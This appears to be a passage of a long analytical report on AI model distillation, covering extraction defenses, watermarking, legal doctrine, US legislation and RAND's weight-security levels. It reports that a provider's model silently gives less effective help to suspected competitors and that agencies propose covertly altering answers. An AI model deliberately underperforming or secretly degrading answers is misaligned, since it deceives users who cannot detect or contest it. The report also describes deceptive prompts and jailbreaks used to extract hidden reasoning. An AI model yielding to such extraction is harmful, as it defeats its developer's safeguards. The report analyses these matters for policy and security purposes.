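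The first few thousand examples may also be much more useful than the next million. If a campaign had been collecting 100 times as much reasoning as its developer could use, losing 99% would do the developer little harm, but if it had been collecting barely enough, losing even half might matter. The companies haven't published enough about the distillers' models to show which case is closer to the truth.

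OpenAI could test how much its new measures reduce copying by training one student model on what a distiller could have extracted before them, and another on what a distiller can extract now. Both students would need the same starting model and plenty of reinforcement learning afterward, since Javaheri and colleagues found that this can remove much of the advantage of full reasoning traces. OpenAI's published experiment was close to this test because it compared full traces with summaries. But a distiller today would have many more summaries than full traces, and would choose the training data accordingly.

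### Tracing copies

A watermark can help a model's owner prove that someone copied the model, but it doesn't prevent copying. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two halves. The model then slightly favors one half, called the green tokens. The halves change from token to token, so readers don't notice the bias.

Ordinary text should contain about 50% green tokens. In a text of *n* tokens, the standard deviation of the number of green tokens is about √*n*/2. If 5,500 of 10,000 tokens are green, that is 500 more than expected, or ten standard deviations, which practically rules out chance.

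A student trained on watermarked text can pick up a weaker version of the same preference. Suppose 51% of the student's tokens are green, when 50% would be expected by chance. In 10,000 tokens, this difference is only two standard deviations, which could be a coincidence, but in a million tokens it is 20 standard deviations. So the teacher's owner can detect a faint watermark by collecting enough of the student's text. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues detected the watermark with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's training text carried it.

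A watermark in a student model's output would be better evidence of copying than the model calling itself Claude, because only the provider knows the secret key. But it would show only that the student had trained on the provider's text. If customers post watermarked answers online, a developer who has never used the API can train on them by accident. Later training might also weaken the watermark. A company would need other evidence, such as account records, to accuse a competitor of breaking its rules.

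Jiang considers watermarks promising because they don't depend on making the answers worse. But I know of no public case in which a company has used one to prove that a competitor distilled its model.

### Costs to customers

Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. But an agent may send 50 requests during a task, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, about 5% of tasks would be interrupted. In practice, the errors are probably concentrated among a few customers whose work resembles distillation, who would be interrupted regularly while most people would never notice. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds, including some it wrongly takes for distillation.

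Other customers have had to change their software. The API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message so that Claude can build on it. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, newer models accept this reasoning only if everything before it in the conversation is unchanged. The rule applies to all API customers using Claude Fable 5.2, but for several other models it applies only to accounts opened since August 31.

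Many legitimate programs change earlier parts of a conversation to shorten it when it gets too long, add reminders, or give the agent new tools. These programs now get an error message unless they remove Claude's earlier reasoning, and Claude may then have to write many more tokens to work things out again. Anthropic offers other ways to make these changes, though some are still in testing.

Another problem, according to the developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, is that a company that removes a password or personal data from a conversation must also remove all of Claude's reasoning after the point where the data first appeared. Claude then has to continue without that reasoning. If a safety filter passes a request to another model, that model also has to continue without it, because it can't read the first model's reasoning.

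The new rules also have some benefits for customers. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so someone who finds a leaked conversation can't get private information from the reasoning. Keeping conversations unchanged also lets the API reuse earlier work, which makes it faster and cheaper.

Hiding reasoning makes agents harder to supervise. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to understand what an agent is doing. O'Shei concedes that written reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. For example, an agent might be about to delete a database that it has mistaken for a test copy. The full reasoning might show the mistake several steps before the delete command, while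 a short summary might leave it out.

The provider can still read the full reasoning and watch for problems, but it doesn't know the customer's systems and might not realize that this database is the real one. A reasonable compromise would be to give the full reasoning to verified customers who need it for supervision, although it could then leak from any of them.

### Costs to outside research

Researchers often use models in ways that look like distillation. They may send thousands of similar questions to study a model's mistakes, or train small models on the answers to learn how distillation works. Lambert notes in Interconnects that Ai2 distilled its open Olmo models partly from closed ones. Stricter enforcement could make such work impossible, or leave it to companies that can negotiate special access. The Frontier Model Forum says it doesn't want to discourage legitimate uses, including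 distillation authorized by the original model's owner. But classifiers can't easily tell which users have legitimate reasons.

The American agencies' September advisory proposes altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. A sensible argument for secrecy is that copiers can learn from a visible block which accounts the company has found, while a silent change might lead them to waste months training on bad data.

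Anyone suspected by mistake would have the same problem and might not find out for a long time. A customer who gets an error message can complain or use another model, but one who gets subtly worse code may put it into a product. Researchers could publish test results for a version of the model that nobody else is using. Jiang's results also give little reason to expect much from wrong answers alone, because the student's mathematics and programming hardly suffered. Wrong answers would probably do even less against a copier who checks them.

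Anthropic has already done something similar for a different purpose. In a June post, Willison quotes its announcement that Claude Fable 5 would silently give less effective help to people using it to develop competing models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It said its measures against distillation attempts, by contrast, would be visible to the user. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions.

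### Why one weak provider can undo the others' work

A developer who wants to train a model on another model's outputs can use any good model as the teacher. Suppose three companies sell models of about the same quality, and two of them cut extraction by 99%. A developer who wants 100,000 reasoning traces can get them all from the third. The first two companies would report excellent results, but the developer's student model would be just as good as if they had no defenses.

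A model with weak defenses can be useful to copiers even if it isn't the best one available. In experiments by Yang, Tao and colleagues, student models trained on outputs from DeepSeek's model did better than those trained on Claude's, though DeepSeek's model was itself a much worse agent. Models with downloadable weights are the least protected, because their owners can't hide the reasoning or ban anyone. If these models keep getting closer to the best closed ones, defenses at Anthropic and OpenAI will mainly protect the skills that open models still lack.

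Conversations that people share online also let developers copy a model without getting past its provider's defenses. Jiang notes that the developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, trained it on 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT. Tying Claude's hidden reasoning to an account now protects that reasoning when a conversation is shared, but anyone who finds the conversation can still read and copy Claude's answers and commands.

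This is why data sharing between companies helps more than the same effort by one company. But it doesn't oblige a company with weak defenses to improve them, and such a company may hesitate if stricter checks would drive customers away. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the industry's defenses necessary but insufficient and argues for government intervention.

Copiers can't use the answers they have already saved to teach a student model what newer models have learned since, so those answers should become less valuable as models improve. A provider would therefore still gain something by protecting its next model, even if its older ones have already leaked.

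## When is rebuilding from behavior lawful?

In the United States and the European Union, people can generally legally write a program that does the same things as another one, as long as they don't copy its code. The law is less settled on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation probably doesn't infringe copyright, but someone who breaks a contract or uses false identities to get the answers may be liable for doing so.

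### Code and function

US copyright law protects the way an author expresses something, but not ideas, processes, systems or methods of operation. If two programmers write code to sort a list of names, each owns the copyright in their own code, and neither can stop other people from sorting names. Only copying infringes, so a programmer who independently writes identical code has not infringed.

A builder who only runs a program and reads its manual is therefore fairly safe under copyright law. The legal question is harder when the builder has to copy the original code to study it.

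Accolade did this around 1990 to make games for Sega's Genesis console without a license. It disassembled the code of three Sega games, wrote a manual describing what the console required, and then programmed its own games. Sega sued because disassembling the code meant copying it. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the copying was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the code and no other way to reach its unprotected, functional parts. The court also let Accolade include 20 to 25 bytes of Sega's code that newer consoles checked for before running a game.

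The same court went further in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix sold a program that played PlayStation games on a Mac. While developing it, Connectix repeatedly copied and ran Sony's BIOS, but the finished product contained none of Sony's code. The court ruled that this copying was also fair use, even if Connectix could have made fewer copies and Sony might sell fewer consoles. Neither decision required developers to use a clean room.

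A copy may also need to reuse the names of the original's functions, because existing programs call them by name. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google had copied about 11,500 lines that name and organize functions in Java, so that programmers who knew the language could write Android apps with familiar commands. Google wrote its own code to carry out those functions. The Supreme Court ruled that the copying was fair use, but it assumed without deciding that copyright covered the lines. A company that copies similar lines from other software may therefore still have to defend itself under fair use, which depends on the facts of each case.

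European law gives builders a firmer right to study a program's behavior. World Programming licensed the statistics software SAS, ran it to see how it behaved, and wrote a competing program that could run customers' SAS scripts, all without having SAS's source code. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that copyright in a program doesn't cover its functions, its programming language or its file formats. Licensees may also observe, study and test the program while using it as the license permits, and the contract can't take away that right.

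World Programming did much worse in the United States, where SAS sued it for breaking the license's ban on reverse engineering and for getting the license by fraud. In 2017, an appeals court upheld an award of about $79 million. A company that copies software without infringing copyright can therefore still owe large damages for breaking a contract.

### The chardet rewrite

chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. For about 20 years it had a copyleft license, which lets anyone change the code but requires them to release modified versions under the same license. In 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had Claude rewrite it and released the new version under a permissive license, which imposes very few conditions.

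Reed Smith describes how Blanchard wrote a design document, started with an empty repository, and told Claude not to look at the old source or use other copyleft code. The rewrite took roughly five days. The new version was reportedly faster and more accurate, and less than 1.3% similar to any earlier version.

Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original chardet, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the license. He argued that the rewrite wasn't done in a clean room, because Blanchard had maintained the old code for years, and that the original license still applied. Blanchard agreed that the usual separation was missing, but said that a clean room is only a way to make sure new code doesn't derive from old code. In Blanchard's view, the similarity scores showed directly that the rewrite didn't derive from the old code.

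I think Blanchard is right about the purpose of a clean room. Having seen the old code isn't infringement, and the old license binds the new version only if that version contains protected parts of the original. But the similarity scores are weaker evidence than Blanchard suggests. Moumoula and colleagues got low scores even for rewrites by agents that could see the original code. A rewrite can also change every line of a program but keep its original organization, which courts sometimes protect.

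Such material could have reached the new chardet through Blanchard, who knew the old design and wrote the new specification, or through Claude, which was very probably trained on chardet. To win, Pilgrim would still have to identify something creative that the new version copied, which is difficult when the similarity is below 1.3%. On the known facts, the old license probably no longer applies, but courts haven't settled the question.

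An AI rewrite may be legally safer when the original code is secret. Anyone who sues over copied code usually has to show that the copier had access to it. Access is plausible for a popular open-source library, because its code may be in the model's training data. It would be much harder to show for a commercial program whose code never leaked.

The new license may also be unenforceable. Reed Smith notes that purely AI-generated code isn't copyrightable, and that it's unclear how much a human has to contribute to change this. If nobody owns the copyright in the new chardet, people can use it without following even the permissive license. Likewise, a company that rebuilds software with AI to avoid someone else's license might be unable to enforce a license on its new version.

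### Copyright and patents for AI models

In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, Hulse, Newby and colleagues ask whether copyright might protect any part of a model against distillation. The distiller never sees the teacher's training code, and it would be hard to call the student's weights a copy of the teacher's. That leaves the teacher's answers, but the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a prompt alone generally doesn't involve enough human authorship to make the output copyrightable.

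Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* adds that OpenAI's terms assign the rights in an answer to the user, so OpenAI would be suing people over text whose rights it had given them. Sokhansanj also thinks copyright in answers would be bad policy, because it would let AI companies control what others do with text that no person at the company wrote.

Hulse and colleagues think patents are more promising. A company with a new kind of model could patent the process of using it to generate answers and training a student model on them. In one study of patent cases between competitors, courts that found infringement issued a permanent injunction, an order to stop infringing, about four times out of five.

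Sokhansanj is more doubtful, since distillation doesn't by itself use a patented method and the leading AI companies haven't accused anyone of infringing their patents this way. Distillation in general is too old to patent, because Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015. The company would need to patent something new about the teacher model and then show that the student learned from that model. It would also have to publish a description of the invention, which it may not want to do if it keeps its methods secret. US patents mainly cover what people do in the United States, while most of the developers accused of distillation train their models elsewhere.

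### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids getting the information by improper means, which under US federal law include misrepresentation and electronic espionage. But it permits reverse engineering, which means starting with a known product and working backward to find out how it was made. The Supreme Court described this as a fair and honest method in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974).

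Sokhansanj argues that ordinary distillation doesn't take a secret, because anyone with an account can get the same kind of answers. The best precedent for the AI companies is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife offered free life insurance quotes on a website, and a competitor's bot collected tens of millions of them, enough to recreate a large part of the database. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that this could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, because nobody could have gathered so many by hand. Legal Layer reports that a later finding of liability for the scraping survived an appeal in 2024.

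A distillation campaign is similarly large and automated. But Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, which the bot copied piece by piece, whereas a language model writes its answers on request. Sokhansanj therefore thinks Compulife marks the outer limit of trade secret law and doesn't cover mass distillation. Legal Layer thinks it might, but admits that no court has tested this.

They also disagree about what happens when a customer accepts terms that forbid distillation and then distills anyway. Legal Layer argues that the customer loses the reverse-engineering defense, because API customers, unlike people who buy a machine and can take it apart, get access only on terms that rule out training a competing model. Courts have enforced similar terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), for example, a federal appeals court upheld a software license that banned reverse engineering.

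Sokhansanj answers that "theft" would have no clear limit if it included every violation of a company's terms. Bowers doesn't help Legal Layer much here because the company that broke the ban was liable for breach of contract, not for taking a trade secret. A ban on training competing models also isn't a promise of secrecy, since customers can usually publish the answers they get. Legal Layer partly accepts this objection, saying that a court might find only a breach of contract if the distiller got access honestly.

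An AI company has a stronger case against someone who lies about who they are to open thousands of accounts, because that is misrepresentation whatever the terms say about training. The company would still have to say which secret the distiller obtained. Legal Layer suggests the model's learned behavior and weights, but distillation doesn't recover the weights, and the company shows the behavior to every customer.

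Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret. Sokhansanj wrote that the analysis would change if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported that distillers extracted some. By that test, the trade secret argument is now stronger, at least for the reasoning traces themselves. The companies make a reasonable effort to keep the reasoning secret by encrypting or summarizing it, and the distillers had to use deceptive prompts to extract it.

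A lawsuit could still fail. The distillers could argue that they only sent prompts and the models chose to answer. They could also argue that the reasoning behind one programming task is worth very little, although a million traces would be harder to dismiss. Sokhansanj mentions an earlier lawsuit that treated jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's restrictions) as a way of stealing trade secrets. Observers considered the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before a court could decide it. Even if a lawsuit over hidden reasoning succeeded, it wouldn't make the millions of ordinary answers trade secrets.

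### Contracts and computer access

Contract law has the simplest answer to distillation. A customer who agreed not to train a competing model on the AI company's answers, and then trained one, probably broke the contract. Hulse and colleagues think it's harder to say what remedy the company would get. A court might award lost profits, but the company would have to show how much business it lost to the student model. It's also unclear whether a court would order the distiller to stop using a model it had already trained.

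A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a developer trains on Claude's answers found on a public website, Anthropic has no contract with that developer. In Legal Layer's view, someone who uses data that another company took improperly could still be liable under trade secret law, but the owner would have to prove that this person knew or had reason to know where the data came from. This is hard to prove once others have cleaned the data and mixed it with other data.

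The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a license plate in a government database for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't violated the act, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he misused it. By the same reasoning, Sokhansanj concludes that a paying customer who breaks a rule against distillation generally hasn't committed computer fraud.

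The AI companies have a better case when a distiller gets around a block. In *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a state website to get protected records. A distiller who uses stolen API keys does something quite similar. Opening a new account under a false name after a ban is probably illegal too, but this is less clear because the provider accepted the new account. Sokhansanj considers this law more promising against mass distillation than trade secret law.

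Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* points out that the United States would struggle to enforce criminal charges under either law against people in China. It therefore recommends starting with export controls and sanctions.

### Action by the US government

On April 23, 2026, the White House published a memorandum titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models", in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accuses foreign organizations, mainly in China, of running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the government promises to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and work with them on defenses. The memorandum also says the government will explore ways to hold distillers accountable,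 but it imposes no penalties.

The main bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. Extraction counts only if the distiller bypassed access controls, used fraudulent or unauthorized credentials, or broke terms that specifically forbid such training. The last condition is much broader than computer fraud after Van Buren, because it would cover a paying customer who used a real name but broke those terms.

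The government would have 180 days to identify attackers and the companies that sell them fraudulent accounts. It would publish the attackers' names, and the president could freeze their assets in the United States. Officials would also have to decide whether to add companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. In the introduced text, this last requirement applies only to attacks after the first assessment, so it wouldn't cover the campaigns of 2026.

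The bill targets foreign companies in any country, not just China and Russia. A French startup that broke an American company's terms could be put on the public list, while an American company that did the same couldn't. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, later proposed adding the text to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends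 in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Members of Congress have proposed at least three other bills:

| Bill | Introduced or announced in 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | July | Let AI companies share more information about attacks |
| BLADE Act | August | Identify foreign distillers and authorize export controls and financial sanctions |
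| AI Cyber Defense Act | October | Have a federal agency write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks |

The first bill, described in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), could remove a practical obstacle, AI companies' uncertainty about antitrust law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that this uncertainty has led them to limit what they tell each other about distillers. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) presents a Senate proposal with much the same goals as Huizenga's bill. The October bill would leave a difficult question to the agency, which would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from ordinary sharing between open models, as Johnson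 (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

The US government could already put companies on the Entity List without a new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, it hadn't done so over distillation. It listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, but Anthropic still accused Zhipu of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. Being on the list makes it harder to buy American chips, but evidently doesn't stop a company from using Claude through fake accounts.

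Freezing assets would be a harsher penalty, but it could also hurt American companies. Just Security warns that it would raise difficult questions for companies that built products on Chinese open-weight models, and would affect payments and hosting.

### China and the European Union

China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the American accusations as baseless, but some of the alleged conduct may also be illegal under Chinese law. A revised law against unfair competition, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses to use fraud or bypass technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. An American company could argue that using fake accounts breaks this rule, but it would have to convince a Chinese court that a model's answers count as data the company holds.

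The EU doesn't appear to have adopted a law specifically on distillation. Legal Layer explains that EU trade secret rules, like American ones, allow reverse engineering but let a contract forbid it. The right to study software, which helped World Programming, probably wouldn't help a distiller, because it belongs to people entitled to use a copy of a program, and an API customer doesn't have a copy.

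Legal Layer considers two other European rules, but neither fits a model's answers very well. The first allows companies to mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. Companies need this exception only if someone has rights in the text, which is doubtful for AI output. The second protects databases that took a substantial investment to build. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the investment must go into collecting, checking or presenting existing material, whereas the money spent on a language model mostly goes into creating new text.

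## Does securing the weights still matter?

Securing a model's weights still matters, but how much depends on what an attacker could get without them. Stealing the weights gains an attacker little if a similar model is free to download. But if a developer has never released its model, attackers can't copy it by training another model on its answers, and theft is one of the few ways to get it.

### The case that it matters less

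Customers pay for what a model does, and every answer shows them some of it. *Distilling The Moat*, a July 2026 blog post, argues that AI companies therefore have very little protection against competitors. Enough queries could in principle reproduce everything useful in a model, but a competitor needs far fewer because it already has its own model and wants only the abilities that model lacks.

The post also gives reasons to doubt that companies can stop the queries. It describes an attack on a free-software website from about five million internet addresses. If MiniMax had spread its 13 million exchanges with Claude evenly over that many addresses, each would have accounted for fewer than three. A distiller could also divide the work among several AI companies and use their free accounts.

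Open-weight models keep catching up. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the post quotes, estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On this view, a company that spends heavily on guarding its weights is protecting abilities that anyone will be able to get by downloading an open-weight model next year.

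Later evidence weakens parts of this argument. The post takes DeepSeek's small number of exchanges in Anthropic's first report as a sign that developers need fewer answers as they get closer to the best models, but Anthropic's later count was far higher. The gap with the best models can also be wide on difficult tasks. The British and American governments' AI testers gave models a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

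The post is mainly about whether AI companies deserve trillion-dollar valuations, and a lead of a few months may not justify them. But those months could matter a great deal for security. If a new model can break into the networks of thousands of businesses, those businesses need the time to fix their software before criminals get an equally capable model.

### Rebuilding the software around a model

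AI agents have succeeded at rebuilding programs. This seems to strengthen the case against guarding weights, because agents may soon be able to rebuild an AI model from a description too. It is already realistic for them to rebuild the software around the model this way.

Anthropic's accidental leak of Claude Code's source code shows how quickly such software can spread. At the end of March 2026, the company published an update that included a source map, a file that converts the scrambled code customers receive back into the code programmers wrote. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an intern at a blockchain startup found the file and posted about 1,900 source files online. Anthropic removed the package promptly, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that people also translated the code into Python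 and other languages.

These rewrites drew on the original code, so they don't show that an agent could rebuild Claude Code from its behavior alone. But Monperrus's agent, built from a 926-word specification, suggests that at least a simple version isn't difficult to build.

Anyone who runs a rewritten Claude Code still has to connect it to a model. A competitor could use the leaked code to improve its own coding agent, but the underlying model would still limit what the agent could do.

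There is no known way to write a large model's weights from a description of what the model does. An agent can rebuild a program by working out the rules the program follows and writing them as code, but nobody can state the rules a large language model follows in enough detail for an agent to do the same. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers together, and a description such as "writes correct Python" doesn't determine the value of any one of them.

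An agent can write the training code, which is ordinary software, but someone then has to run it on a huge amount of data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone imitating an existing model can spend far less by starting from a pretrained model, but still has to train it.

AI agents might find methods that make training cheaper, and a competitor might steal those methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such methods. They are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. So a company can keep its weights secure and still lose its lead to a competitor who learns how it trained them and has enough computing power to do the same.

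### How much information do the answers contain?

A distiller's answers usually contain too little information to determine the teacher's weights. Suppose a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 200,000. If every token were equally likely, each one would carry log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits of information, which is the most that one token of text can carry. If MiniMax's 13 million answers had 2,000 tokens each, as in the earlier cost estimate, they would contain 26 billion tokens and at most

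26 billion × 17.6 bits ≈ 458 billion bits ≈ 57 GB.

A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 1,000 GB. The answers could therefore supply at most about 6% of the information needed to specify arbitrary weights of that size.

Real answers contain much less information because most of their tokens are predictable. If the copier's own model already gave a token a 97% probability, seeing it adds only −log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.04 bits. A token with a 50% probability adds one bit. At an average of one bit per token, the 26 billion tokens contain about 3 GB. Some of that doesn't help the copier, because models often choose at random between several likely tokens, and the result of a random choice reveals little about the weights.

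Alibaba's campaign was much larger, and the length of its answers makes a big difference:

| Exchanges | Tokens per answer | At most (17.6 bits per token) | At one bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 2,000 | 57 GB | 3 GB |
| 151 million | 2,000 | 664 GB | 38 GB |
| 151 million | 25,000 | 8,300 GB | 472 GB |

With very long answers, the upper limit is well above 1 TB, so it no longer rules out a complete copy. The one-bit estimate is still below 1 TB, but developers can often round weights to 4 bits without much loss, which would reduce the target to 500 GB. Token probabilities carry extra information. If an API returned 20 of them per token, at 16 bits each, even 26 billion tokens could come with about 1 TB of data. A copier would then have enough bits in principle, but would still need a way to solve for the weights, and nobody has found one for a whole large model.

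None of this prevents useful imitation, because a student model already has its own weights and the teacher's answers only have to adjust them. In s1, for example, training on 1,000 reasoning traces greatly improved a model's mathematics. If each trace had 5,000 tokens, together they contained at most 11 MB of information, about as much as a few photographs.

The same calculation suggests that distillation will miss some facts and rare skills. A few gigabytes of training data are plenty to teach a student model to fix software, but they can't hold everything in a terabyte of weights.

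### What a thief gets that a distiller doesn't

| | Stealing the weights | Distilling the model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The exact model, including skills nobody has asked about | Mainly the skills in the collected answers |
| Speed | Hours to copy the files, but perhaps months to break in | Days to months of queries, then training |
| Computing power | Enough to run the model | Enough to train a student and run it |
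| Unreleased models | Within reach | Out of reach without query access |
| Safeguards | The company's filters stay behind, and the thief can train away refusals | The filters stay behind, and the student may learn few refusals |
| Monitoring | The company sees nothing after the theft | The company sees the queries, but not how people use the student |
| Detection | Possibly none for years | Large campaigns leave account and payment records |
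| Cutting off access | Impossible once the thief has a copy | Possible, but saved answers and trained students remain |

Distillation and weight theft are most alike in how people can use the resulting model. Once a distiller has trained a student, the teacher's owner can't monitor the student or switch it off, any more than it could a stolen model. A hacker who wants a model without safeguards doesn't much care whether it was stolen or distilled. The two routes differ in how capable the model is and how soon the hacker can have it.

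A thief needs few resources to start using a stolen model. One terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 GB each, and the calculations require a few more chips. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Serving millions of customers would take many more chips, so a company or country that is short of chips would gain less from the theft.

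A stolen model is also the ideal teacher for distillation. Its new owner can read all its reasoning and every token probability, run as many queries as the chips allow, and use it to score a student model's output token by token. OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections for hidden reasoning wouldn't slow down someone who had the weights, so a company that wants its defenses against distillation to last must also protect its weights.

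Theft is also harder to notice than copying through queries. Anthropic could count DeepSeek's requests, but a company may not know that its weights have been stolen. RAND reports that most highly skilled hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-equipped states.

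Chinese developers' efforts to collect answers from AI models are weak evidence that they don't have those models' weights. The evidence is weak because an intelligence agency might steal a model and not share it, and a company with stolen weights might still query the public version to hide where its knowledge came from.

### RAND's security levels

RAND identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to planting spy chips and seizing a data center by force. Most have worked against real organizations, though usually not AI companies. A thief needs only one to work, so even excellent defenses against hackers aren't enough if an employee can steal a copy.

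Based partly on interviews with 32 experts, the report defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them |
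| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to reach because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined superpower.

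The large size of the weights helps defenders. A thief could send 1 TB over an ordinary 1 gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If hardware limited outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 93 days, giving the company much more time to notice. That limit would still allow about 57,000 tokens of text per second, but a busy service needs many times that. The experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits are worthwhile.

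RAND treats copying through an API as part of securing the weights, and counts model extraction and distillation among its 38 attack routes. The experts' opinions on the difficulty of extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Two years later, the published attacks on large commercial models still recover no more than the last layer. At level 3, RAND recommends limiting the number of queries from one set of login details. This is a sensible defence against a single persistent customer but is much less effective against campaigns that use thousands of accounts.

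*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 4 Financial Times article in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies' current security at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) covers the same news but puts both below level 3. Either way, the companies could probably stop most criminals but not a skilled team working for a government.

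### What developers promise

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends stronger security as models become more dangerous. It recommends a little more than RAND's level 2 for a model that could help people carry out severe cyberattacks or make certain weapons. It recommends level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development, and level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams of AI researchers at a similar cost.

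One reason Google gives for not going beyond security level 3 sooner is that it expects faster AI development to come from models combined with software and working methods, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. But ordinary software is becoming easy to rebuild, and a skilled thief might be able to replace much of what Google keeps around the model. Google's argument therefore depends on how much of the advantage comes from internal data and experience that agents can't easily recreate.

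In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. It says the whole industry would probably need security close to level 4 for models that could automate AI research or replace scarce experts in creating new biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone, but it does commit to completing research projects on unusually strong security against the best-equipped attackers.

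An older version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now considers some of those commitments sensible only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. But if Anthropic has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

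OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during the development of a model with "Critical" capabilities, even one the company doesn't plan to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that threshold in hacking, and that the framework needed to be rewritten.

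All three companies allow themselves to do less if competitors do less. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others use for similar models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed changes if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk didn't increase. This is reasonable when a similar model is already easy to steal or download. But if every company bases its security on what the others do, they could all stay near level 3 while their models become much more valuable to thieves.

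### Hiding only part of a model

Some customers, such as hospitals, can't send their data to an outside company and want to run a model on their own machines. The developer then has to put the weights where the customer might copy them. Special hardware can hide data even from the machine's owner, but running an entire large model inside it is too slow.

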